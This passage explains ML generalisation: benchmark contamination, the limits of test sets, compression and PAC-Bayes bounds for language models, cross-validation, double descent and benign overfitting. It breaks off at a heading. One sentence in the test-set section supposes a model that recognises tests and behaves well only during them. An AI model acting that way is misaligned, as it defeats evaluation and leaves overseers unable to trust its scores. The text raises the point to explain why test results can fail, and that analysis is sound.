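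Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for matching text, which misses problems that are the same in substance but worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such semantic duplicates. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Part of the data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, though the Olmo team has since fixed this error.

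Spiesberger and colleagues then trained three models on data containing duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The data had four duplicates per problem in 10,000 training examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data, rose by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Memorised answers can't explain this gain, so by the definition of the population loss the models had generalised to new MuSR problems. But people read a MuSR score as a measure of reasoning in general. In separate experiments with heavier contamination, Olmo's MuSR score rose by about 20 points, but its score on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve. This is weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because Olmo scored close to chance on the puzzles both before and after. Training on duplicates of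 MBPP did improve results on a second programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 per cent.

Contamination has also reached benchmarks that developers use to track frontier progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws, such as automatic checks that reject correct solutions, in 59.4 per cent of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Because such flaws lower scores and contamination raises them, readers cannot tell from a score alone how large either effect is.

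### What a sound test set leaves open

The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the test set, even if the set is large, uncontaminated and previously unused. Suppose 95 per cent of the papayas at a market are of a local variety, on which a classifier makes 1 per cent errors, and the rest are of an imported variety, on which it makes 40 per cent. Its population loss at this market is just under 3 per cent, and a good test set will give an estimate close to that. If the imported share rises to half, the loss rises to 20.5 per cent, even though the classifier's error rate on each variety is unchanged. The ImageNet replication found accuracy drops of 11 to 14 points even though the researchers were trying to keep the distribution the same.

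The model must also be unable to distinguish the test inputs from those it receives in use. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during tests, and its score would then give no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

Models with equal test scores can also be very different functions. Two classifiers that each have a 2 per cent error rate may disagree on up to 4 per cent of inputs from the test distribution, and on every input that this distribution never produces. In the nineteen-number example, suppose the source produced only the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The rule f(x) = x and the cubic would then both have a population loss of zero, and no test set from that source could separate them, even though they disagree on all sixteen other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this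 problem underspecification. A larger test set from the same source doesn't solve it, so choosing between such models requires examples from elsewhere or some other knowledge of how they work.

Rare failures can escape a test set too. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). When p is above 3/n, this probability is below 5 per cent. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations, because this gives a margin of zero after a perfect score.

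After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. A system that answers a million questions a day could still fail 300 times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

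## Is held-out performance the only evidence?

Training loss alone can't show that a network generalises, because networks also reach zero training loss on random labels. Any substitute for a test set therefore needs other information. Researchers have tried description length, the size of the weights, examples not yet used in training, and an understanding of how the network computes its answers.

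### Guarantees from the training data

The weighted version of the finite-class bound, with a weight P(h) fixed in advance for each function h, also works when the training loss is not zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

L(h; D) ≤ L(h; S) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The weights P(h) are called a prior. One way to choose them is to fix a file format in advance and give more weight to functions with shorter files. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Wilson describes training a network by any method, measuring its training loss and compressed file size, and putting both numbers into the formula. The bound holds even if the prior doesn't match the training method or favour the true rule, though a poor choice of prior makes it loose.

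Suppose a network makes no mistakes on a million training examples with two labels, and its file compresses to 20,000 bits. At δ = 0.05, its population loss is at most 8.3 per cent. A network that had memorised a million random labels would almost certainly need a file of about a million bits, and the bound would then be 59 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. A 20,000-bit file is too small to store a million arbitrary labels, so the first network can't have fitted its training data by memorising the labels.

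PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single function to a probability distribution Q over weights. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. The divergence is small if Q is broad and lies close to P. If all the weights in a large region fit the data about equally well, a rough description of the weights is enough, which takes fewer bits.

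Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get the first nonvacuous bounds, meaning bounds better than the trivial guarantee, for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights. After ordinary training, they ran gradient descent again to find the Q with the smallest bound.

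For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.13 bits per training image, which meant the error rate was at most 16.1 per cent. When the same architecture learned random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was above 100 per cent, so the method distinguishes true labels from random ones. But it is much less precise than a test set. The error rate on held-out images was around 3 per cent, while the bounds for the six networks trained on true labels ranged from 16 to 22 per cent. The bounds also apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, not to the network that ordinary training produced.

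### From digits to language models

The formula doesn't apply directly to a language model's loss on individual tokens. That loss, −log₂ of the probability the model gave the token, can be arbitrarily large, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss on any token is then at most log₂(V/α) bits. To handle the dependence between tokens, they treated each document as one independent example.

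There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model has to be extremely compressible. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, while restricting changes in the weights to a random space of far fewer dimensions. The table compares the results with those for the digit classifier.

| Model | What the bound covers | Bound | Held-out loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
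| Digit classifier, 600 hidden units | A version with random weights drawn from Q | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | The compressed model | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 small, trained normally | The full model | 70.76 bits | 4.35 bits | 15.62 bits |

The compressed model has a useful guarantee but often writes ungrammatical text. The normal model predicts far better, but its guarantee is worthless.

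Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, narrowed this difference by counting every token as an example. This is valid because Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, covers certain dependent sequences. With 1.2 trillion tokens in the denominator, much milder compression is enough, so they could use already trained LLaMA2 models with each weight rounded to 2 bits. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-weight model, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bounds were worse for larger models because, although these generally had a lower training loss, a file ten times as long makes the square-root term about three times as large.

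Token-level bounds guarantee less than document-level ones because they take the contexts in the dataset as fixed and cover only new draws of the next token. They therefore don't apply to new documents. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, and that the quantity they bound has a correlation of about 0.98 with accuracy on other tasks. That correlation is weak support because it comes from GPT-2 models of only four sizes.

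A comparison with Markov chains is more convincing. A Markov chain of order k predicts the next token from a table of what followed each run of k tokens in the training text. The chain's bound rose from 10.5 bits for k = 1 to 15.3 for k = 2 and 22.4 for k = 4, while the bound for GPT-2 models limited to the same contexts fell from 11.1 to 9.0 and then 7.9. A table for longer runs stores more of the text, so its description is longer. GPT-2 uses the longer context without needing as much storage.

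Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 nats. The guarantee again covers a rounded and smoothed model. They computed such bounds for the Pythia models, a family with public training data, and found that the bounds improved with model size. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it could not be rounded successfully.

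Wilson holds that bounds of this kind explain why large networks generalise. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, disagree. They examined compression bounds for image classifiers and found that the compressed networks made many mistakes on their training data. As the training set grew, this training error rose towards the test error, while the complexity term KL(Q‖P) hardly changed. The bounds were tight mainly because the compression method produced networks that fitted the training data poorly. The GPT-2 figures have the same weakness. Compression bounds prove that a network has learned something beyond its training examples, but they account for only part of how well the original network predicts.

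### Can uniform convergence explain the gap?

Other bounds rely on training to keep the weights small or close to their starting values, and apply uniform convergence only to the networks within that region. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on a five-layer network trained on different numbers of MNIST images. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of images, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With four times the data, the error fell by almost half, while the bounds rose by a factor of at least about 2.6. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more images to fit. They behaved better with larger batches of images per training step.

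Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that for some linear classifiers and neural networks, no choice of region gives a useful bound. They took the smallest possible class, containing only the functions that gradient descent returns on the problem. Every function in it had a test error of at most ε, yet uniform convergence could not guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than 1 − ε.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose that inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1 and that the correct label is always 1. A learner returns a function that is right everywhere except at −x for each training input x. Its training loss is 0, and so is its population loss, because a new input practically never hits one of those points. But the learner could also have returned the function it would learn from the mirrored training set, which is wrong on every example in the actual training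 set. That function has a population loss of 0 and a training loss of 1. A uniform convergence bound must hold for this function too, so it can't guarantee a gap below 1, even though every function in the class has a population loss of 0. Nagarajan and Kolter likewise describe networks whose decision boundaries are simple overall but have "microscopic complexities".

This doesn't contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if it has the uniform convergence property. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learnability in general, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

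Compression partly avoids the problem. In the toy case, a file for the learned function has to list all the exceptional points, so the function's bound is loose. Deleting the exceptions leaves the function "always 1", which has a very short file and a tight bound. This may be why the successful bounds apply to compressed or randomly perturbed networks and not to the originals. It doesn't refute Nagarajan and Kolter, who show that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original classifiers are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

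### Measures that predict the gap

A quantity could be useful without guaranteeing anything if it reliably predicted which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap. Candidates include weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, and flatness, which measures how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

The size of the weights and the flatness of the loss around them can both change when the function does not. The one-unit networks 1·max(1·x, 0) and 0.1·max(10·x, 0) compute the same function, but the sum of their squared weights is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. Adding 0.1 to the output weight raises the slope from 1 to 1.1 in the first network and from 1 to 2 in the second. By this test, the loss is much flatter around the first network, even though the two networks make identical predictions on new data. More careful measures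 correct for such rescaling.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 generalisation measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with systematically varied settings. Some measures looked promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), looking at worst cases as well as averages. Each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of the settings.

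Zhang and Louis show that small changes in training can greatly change a measure. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They tracked the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output and is unaffected by the rescaling above. With one common training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000 but barely changed the test error.

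A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The best measure was a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in test error as the training sets grew. However, Zhang and Louis estimate this probability with a Gaussian process in place of the network, so the measure can't reflect any effect of the training method.

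They also discuss the objection that a good measure should respond to the training algorithm, since the algorithm affects which function the network learns. They agree, but only where the predictions change as well. That seems right, and the path norm doesn't meet this condition. The only way to find out whether a measure predicts the generalisation gap is to compare it with test loss. Until a measure predicts the gap reliably across settings, it can't replace a test set.

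### Holding data out in other ways

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains the model n times, each time without one of the n examples, and averages the losses on the omitted examples. Deleting the pair 8, 8 in the nineteen-number example was one round of this, and it separated the lookup table from the straight line. K-fold cross-validation takes less computation because it splits the data into K parts and trains only K times, leaving out one part each time.

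Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, state the principle behind both methods. On average over possible datasets, the loss on k omitted examples equals the population loss of a model trained on n − k examples. This requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new example could equally have been one of the old ones. If a photo collection contains five copies of every picture, a lookup table will score perfectly under leave-one-out because copies of each omitted picture stay in the training set, but it will still fail on new pictures. The scores also measure the training procedure on slightly less data rather than the final network.

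When a model sees each example only once, each batch is held-out data until the model trains on it. If the examples come in random order, the loss on a batch just before that training step estimates the model's population loss at that moment. The estimate becomes too optimistic in a second epoch, or when later batches contain copies of earlier examples.

Finzi and colleagues use these losses to estimate how much information the weights have absorbed. They add up the loss on each token when it first appears in training, then subtract the finished model's losses on the same tokens. If the average loss is 3.2 nats at first and 3.0 nats at the end, over a billion tokens, the model has absorbed at most roughly 290 million bits, however many weights it has. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew only with about the square root of the number of weights. It was still higher than the number of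 bits in the rounded weights, and they expect it to be lower only once models reach around 20 to 30 billion weights.

Litman and Guo's own method, published in May 2026, applies leave-one-out to a single training step. They describe it as an exact objective for the population loss that needs no validation data. Each example in a batch of size b takes a turn as the test example, while the others determine the step. For a small step, the improvement on example a is proportional to the product of its gradient with the average gradient of the others. For a single weight, averaging over all the examples gives

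μ² − σ²/(b − 1),

where μ is the mean of the b gradients and σ² is their variance. The method changes the weight only if this is positive, which means that the examples agree enough about the direction for the step to help on an example left out of it. With gradients 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the result is 4 − 0.1, so the weight changes. With 6, −4, 5, −3 and 1, it is 1 − 4.1, so the weight stays put, although ordinary gradient descent would have moved it.

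With this rule, a small transformer reached 95 per cent held-out accuracy on a modular arithmetic task after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard training algorithm. When a small language model learned from human preferences, 30 per cent of which had been swapped, the rule raised its accuracy in picking the preferred answer from 56.6 to 64.1 per cent.

The phrase "no validation data" needs some qualification, because the method does hold data out, one example at a time for one step at a time. It estimates how fast the population loss is falling, so it does not replace a test of the finished network. It also assumes that the current batch is independent of everything the optimiser has done so far, and Litman and Guo note that repeated epochs break this assumption. The arithmetic task has only about 2,300 training examples, so 5,950 steps must have used them more than once.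 The results on that task are therefore evidence that the rule trains networks well, but not that its estimate is exact there. Litman and Guo measured the rule's benefit on held-out examples.

### Proofs from a network's mechanism

In the nineteen-number example, we could prove that f(x) = x is correct by checking all nineteen inputs. This quickly becomes impractical. A network that has to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 17 million possible inputs.

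Knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose it finds the largest number by giving larger numbers more weight, then copies that number to the output. Checking how it compares each pair of numbers takes about 4,000 comparisons, and the results can be used to derive a lower limit on its accuracy over all 17 million inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) develops this approach for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of the network, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a shorter proof, so the method also tests the explanation.

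In 2024, these proofs covered transformers with a single layer of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, and none of the other layers found in ordinary language models. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable structure. A proof must allow for all of them doing the most possible harm at once, so the worst cases add up. This would presumably be worse in larger networks.

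A proof of this kind also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest number" has one, but nobody can write down a formula for which photographs show a cat, so the correct answers for such tasks have to come from labelled examples.

Evidence of generalisation can come from sources other than held-out performance, but each requires something besides the training loss. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds require a prior fixed before seeing the data, cross-validation and similar methods require examples not used in training, and proofs require knowledge of the mechanism. For large networks, only examples not used in training have so far given precise estimates of the loss on new data.

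## How does the gap between training and test loss depend on model size?

In linear regression, where we can calculate both losses exactly, the gap between training and test loss grows with the number of weights until the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size the gap can shrink again, and networks often behave similarly. The U-shaped curve that textbooks often draw of test loss against model size leaves out this later decrease. In that curve, test loss first falls because a larger model captures more of the pattern, then rises because the model also fits more of the noise.

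### Four parts of the test loss

Test loss estimates population loss, which has four parts. Let L* be the lowest population loss that any function could have. Within the hypothesis class, let g be the function with the lowest population loss and h the one with the lowest training loss. If training returns f, then

L(f; D) = L* + [L(g; D) − L*] + [L(h; D) − L(g; D)] + [L(f; D) − L(h; D)].

- Noise, L*, remains because the inputs do not fully determine the labels.
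- Approximation error, the first bracket, is the cost of considering only functions in the class.
- Estimation error, the second, is the cost of choosing by training loss instead of population loss.
- Optimisation error, the third, arises when training does not reach the lowest training loss. It can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a better function.

The last three parts add up to the excess loss, or excess risk. (Some texts, including Sterkenburg and colleagues, count the noise as part of the approximation error.) Enlarging the class can only reduce the approximation error, but it usually gives the learner more ways to fit noise, which raises the estimation error. Adding the two errors produces the U-shaped curve.

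This split becomes ambiguous when a model can interpolate, because many functions then have zero training loss and the estimation error depends on which of them we call h.

### Fresh labels at the same inputs

Suppose each label is a weighted sum of p input numbers plus random noise with variance σ². We fit the p weights to n examples by least squares, which minimises the squared training loss. We first test the fit on fresh labels at the same n inputs.

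The n labels form a vector in n-dimensional space. As the weights vary, the model's outputs on the training inputs cover a p-dimensional subspace, and the least squares fit is the point in it closest to the labels. The true values lie in this subspace, so only the noise can cause errors. The noise vector has an expected squared length of nσ², spread evenly over all n dimensions, so pσ² of it falls inside the subspace and (n − p)σ² outside.

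- The model cannot fit the part outside, which leaves a training loss of σ²(1 − p/n).
- The model does fit the part inside, which moves its outputs away from the true values by pσ²/n on average. Fresh labels have their own noise as well, so the loss on them is σ²(1 + p/n).

With n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, the training loss is 0.8 and the loss on fresh labels is 1.2. Each additional weight widens the gap by 0.02. Classical rules for choosing a model, such as Colin Mallows's, correct for the gap by adding 2σ²p/n to the training loss.

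At p = 100, the training loss is 0 and the loss on fresh labels is 2. Adding more weights changes neither number, because every model that interpolates gives the same outputs at the training inputs. Curth points out that the loss therefore cannot fall a second time in this setting, and she thinks this is one reason statisticians did not notice the second fall earlier.

### New inputs

In most applications, the test inputs are new too. For squared loss, the excess loss averaged over possible training sets is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The squared bias measures how far the average prediction is from the true value, and the variance measures how much predictions change from one training set to another.

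Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculate both for inputs that are independent standard normal numbers. When p exceeds n, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data, and they take the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the smallest-norm fit. (Gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the same fit.) If the model includes every input that matters, the variance is

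- σ² · p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2, and
- σ² · n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

It is infinite in between. The squared bias is zero for p ≤ n and ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) for p > n, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The table gives the results for n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5.

| Weights p | Training loss | Variance | Squared bias | Population loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
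| 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 98 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 180 | 0 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 5.61 | 5.61 |

Fitting one weight to one training example shows where the peak comes from. If the label is βx plus noise ε, the fitted weight is off by ε/x, so when x is 0.01, noise of size 1 makes the weight wrong by 100. With n examples and nearly n weights, some combination of the inputs almost always varies very little across the training set, and the fit divides the noise by that small variation.

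Adding weights removes the problem. With one example and p inputs, the smallest-norm fit spreads the noise over all the weights. The squared error in the weights is then ε² divided by the sum of the squared inputs. That sum is about p, so it is rarely close to zero when p is large. The average error is σ²/(p − 2), which is the formula above with n = 1.

### Why the second fall can stop short

In the table, the variance is lower at p = 1,000 than at p = 20, but the population loss is much higher because of the bias. The smallest-norm weights are always a combination of the n training inputs, so they lie in an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. On average, such a subspace contains only a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weights, so with 1,000 weights and 100 examples the fit misses 90 per cent of it. The population loss at p = 1,000 is 5.61, only slightly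 better than the loss of 6 from predicting zero for every input.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that for problems of this kind the lowest loss always occurs below n. If ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², every interpolating fit is worse than predicting zero, so a small norm does not guarantee good predictions. This supports a more general argument by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links the simplicity of a single interpolating function to generalisation without further assumptions about the problem.

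The second fall in test loss can go lower than the first if small models leave out inputs that matter. An omitted input acts as extra noise, so σ² in the variance formulas becomes σ² plus the sum of the squared true weights of the omitted inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example with 100 inputs, 40 training examples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the model adds inputs in random order, the loss starts at 1.04 with no inputs, rises to infinity around 40 inputs, then falls to its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100.

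However, the order in which the model adds inputs matters a great deal. In a second version, the squared true weights fall off as 1/j² and the model adds the most important inputs first. The same formula then gives the lowest loss, 0.12, with about 14 inputs, and a loss of 0.67 with all 100. Belkin and colleagues note that random order is closer to much of machine learning, where there are many features but nobody knows which ones matter.

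Hastie and colleagues also study a case in which every input is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. More inputs then provide more information about these quantities, so the loss can keep falling however large p becomes. They consider this case closer to the behaviour of neural networks.

Regularisation can remove the peak. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the fitted weights w, which stops the fit from dividing by very small numbers. When the inputs are independent, ridge regression with the best λ beats the smallest-norm fit at every model size, and leave-one-out cross-validation finds a suitable λ. With hidden quantities and very many inputs, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolating does as well as the best ridge fit.

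### Double descent in networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. As model size grows, the test loss falls, rises towards the interpolation threshold (the smallest size at which the model fits all the training data), and then falls again. They found the pattern in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression on random features. In many but not all of their experiments, the largest models did better than the best model below the threshold.

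Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise, for up to 4,000 epochs (a set-up reviewed in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, 2024). Test error peaked at the widths where the networks could only just fit the training set.

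They located the peak with a quantity they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure still reaches a training error close to zero. It depends on the architecture, the training time and the data as well as on the number of weights. The peak should appear wherever this number is close to the number of training examples, and there are several ways to get there:

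- Size: a wider network can fit more examples.
- Training time: a network can fit more examples if it trains for longer, so the test error of a large enough network can fall, rise and fall again during a single run.
- Data: adding examples can bring a network that interpolates comfortably back to the threshold. In some cases, Nakkiran and colleagues found that even four times as much data made the test performance worse.

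*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains how adding training examples can also increase test loss in linear regression. With p fixed at 100 and the other values as in the table above, the excess loss rises from 3.5 with 50 examples to 10.5 with 90, then falls to 1.0 with 200. Extra data is harmful only near the threshold, and only because the fit there has no regularisation.

Label noise makes the peak higher. In the linear formulas, the variance is proportional to σ². For networks, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes double descent as more pronounced when more labels are wrong. According to *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), noise also moves the peak towards larger models, which makes sense because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. The same paper reports that some combinations of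 network and task have no peak. A peak can also occur without label noise, because patterns the model cannot represent act as noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that the loss becomes infinite near p = n even in a problem with no noise.

The experiments with the clearest peaks differ from normal training practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises work by Nakkiran and colleagues, specifies that the effect appears without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that ordinary training methods should make it disappear, and observes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. Double descent is therefore more useful as evidence that larger models need not overfit more than as a warning to engineers to avoid a particular model size.

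### Would a better measure of size restore the U?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the number of weights is the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis. They re-examined the experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression and found that in each one, the way weights are added changes exactly where the second fall in test loss begins. In the tree experiment, a single tree grows until it can't split the data any further, after which the only way to add weights is to average over several trees. Test loss follows a U or levels off as the single tree grows, and it falls and levels off as the number of trees grows. Plotting the second curve after the first produces the double descent.

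The change is harder to see in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that above p = n, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to summarising the inputs as n combinations and then fitting a weight to each. Adding inputs improves the combinations, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. They could move the peak away from the interpolation threshold, remove it or create several peaks by changing when they switched from adding combinations to adding inputs. They could also produce a second fall in models that never fit their training data perfectly.

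They propose counting effective parameters instead. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)·yᵢ. The effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training points gives each label a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. When this number is computed on inputs outside the training set, plotting test loss against it turns the double descent curves back into U shapes.

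In the Gaussian example, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is n times the variance divided by σ². It is 25 for p = 20 weights, about 1,100 for p = 110 and 11 for p = 1,000. By this measure, the model with 1,000 weights is simpler than the one with 20. At the training inputs, the effective number is 100 for every model with at least 100 weights.

The calculation also shows that when the sᵢ do not depend on the labels, the effective number is just the variance on another scale. This is a weakness of the measure, because the loss would then be expected to rise with it eventually. The measure describes how strongly a finished fit averages out noise, but it can only be calculated after the fit is made, so it does not explain why larger models do more averaging. Curth and colleagues also deliberately left deep networks out of the study. Curth later reported that related work on networks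 found the same difference between training and test inputs when interpolation was harmless.

Researchers disagree somewhat over how to measure a model's complexity. An older measure, effective dimensionality, is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that it cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not decrease once the number of weights, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n. Wilson reported in 2025 that it closely follows the second fall in test loss, both in a network and in a linear model with random features. Both agree that the raw number of weights is a poor measure of complexity.

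### A floor under the gap

The papaya predictor that repeated every recorded mistake had a gap of 0.1, although no function could do better on new papayas. Any model that interpolates noisy labels has a gap for the same reason. Its training loss is zero, and its population loss is at least L*, so

gap = L(f; D) − 0 = L* + excess loss ≥ L*.

In regression, the minimum gap is σ². Once a model interpolates, its size can affect only the excess loss.

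### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In 2022, Neil Mallinar and colleagues sorted interpolating methods by what happens to their excess loss as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. Overfitting, which here means interpolating noisy labels, is benign if the excess loss goes to zero, tempered if it approaches a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if predictions end up no better than guessing. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) stresses that these categories describe a sequence of ever larger problems. Strictly speaking, they don't apply to a single trained network.

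Predicting with the label of the nearest training example overfits in a tempered way. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. With enough data, the nearest example has the same true label as the new one, so the prediction disagrees with the new example's recorded label only if exactly one of the two recorded labels is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The best possible predictor has an error rate of 0.10, and the difference of 0.08 remains however much data there is.

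Overfitting in linear regression with independent inputs of equal variance can be tempered or catastrophic, depending on how p grows with n. If p = n + 2, the variance is nσ², which grows without limit as n increases. If p = 2n, the variance approaches σ² and the bias term is ‖β‖²/2. Overfitting cannot be benign here, because the variance disappears only if p becomes much larger than n, and the bias disappears only if p stays close to n.

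Inputs of unequal variance make benign overfitting possible. Bartlett and three co-authors proved the condition for linear regression in 2020, and Bartlett and colleagues describe it in their survey. The inputs must vary strongly in only a few directions, k of them, and weakly in very many others. If the weak directions have variances λᵢ, their effective dimension is R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals their number when all the λᵢ are the same. Up to constant factors, the variance of the smallest-norm fit is then

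σ² · (k/n + n/R).

Overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n, R is much larger than n, and the total variance of the weak directions is small compared with n.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise variance σ² = 1, and the labels depend on 5 inputs of variance 1. Another 100,000 inputs, each of variance 0.0001, are unrelated to the labels. Least squares on the 5 useful inputs has a training loss of 0.995 and a population loss of 1.005. The smallest-norm fit on all 100,005 inputs has a training loss of 0 and a population loss of about 1.015. The gap between the two losses is about a hundred times as large for the second fit, but its population loss is only about 1 per cent higher.

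The useless inputs do little harm because each training example has its own pattern of them, almost perpendicular to all the others. The fit stores each label's noise in the weights along that example's pattern. A new example's pattern hardly overlaps with the stored ones, so the stored noise has little effect on the prediction. Bartlett and colleagues describe such a fit as the sum of a simple component that is useful for prediction and a spiky component that matches the training labels. The weak inputs also act like a ridge penalty and shrink the five useful weights by about 1 per cent.

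*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered methods in terms of information. Every interpolating method has to store the noise in its training labels, which comes to about 4,700 bits for 10,000 binary labels with one in ten wrong. With benign methods, none of this noise affects predictions at new inputs, while with tempered methods a fixed fraction does. Both store the same amount of noise, so the amount memorised can't explain the gap between training and test loss.

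### Which kind are neural networks?

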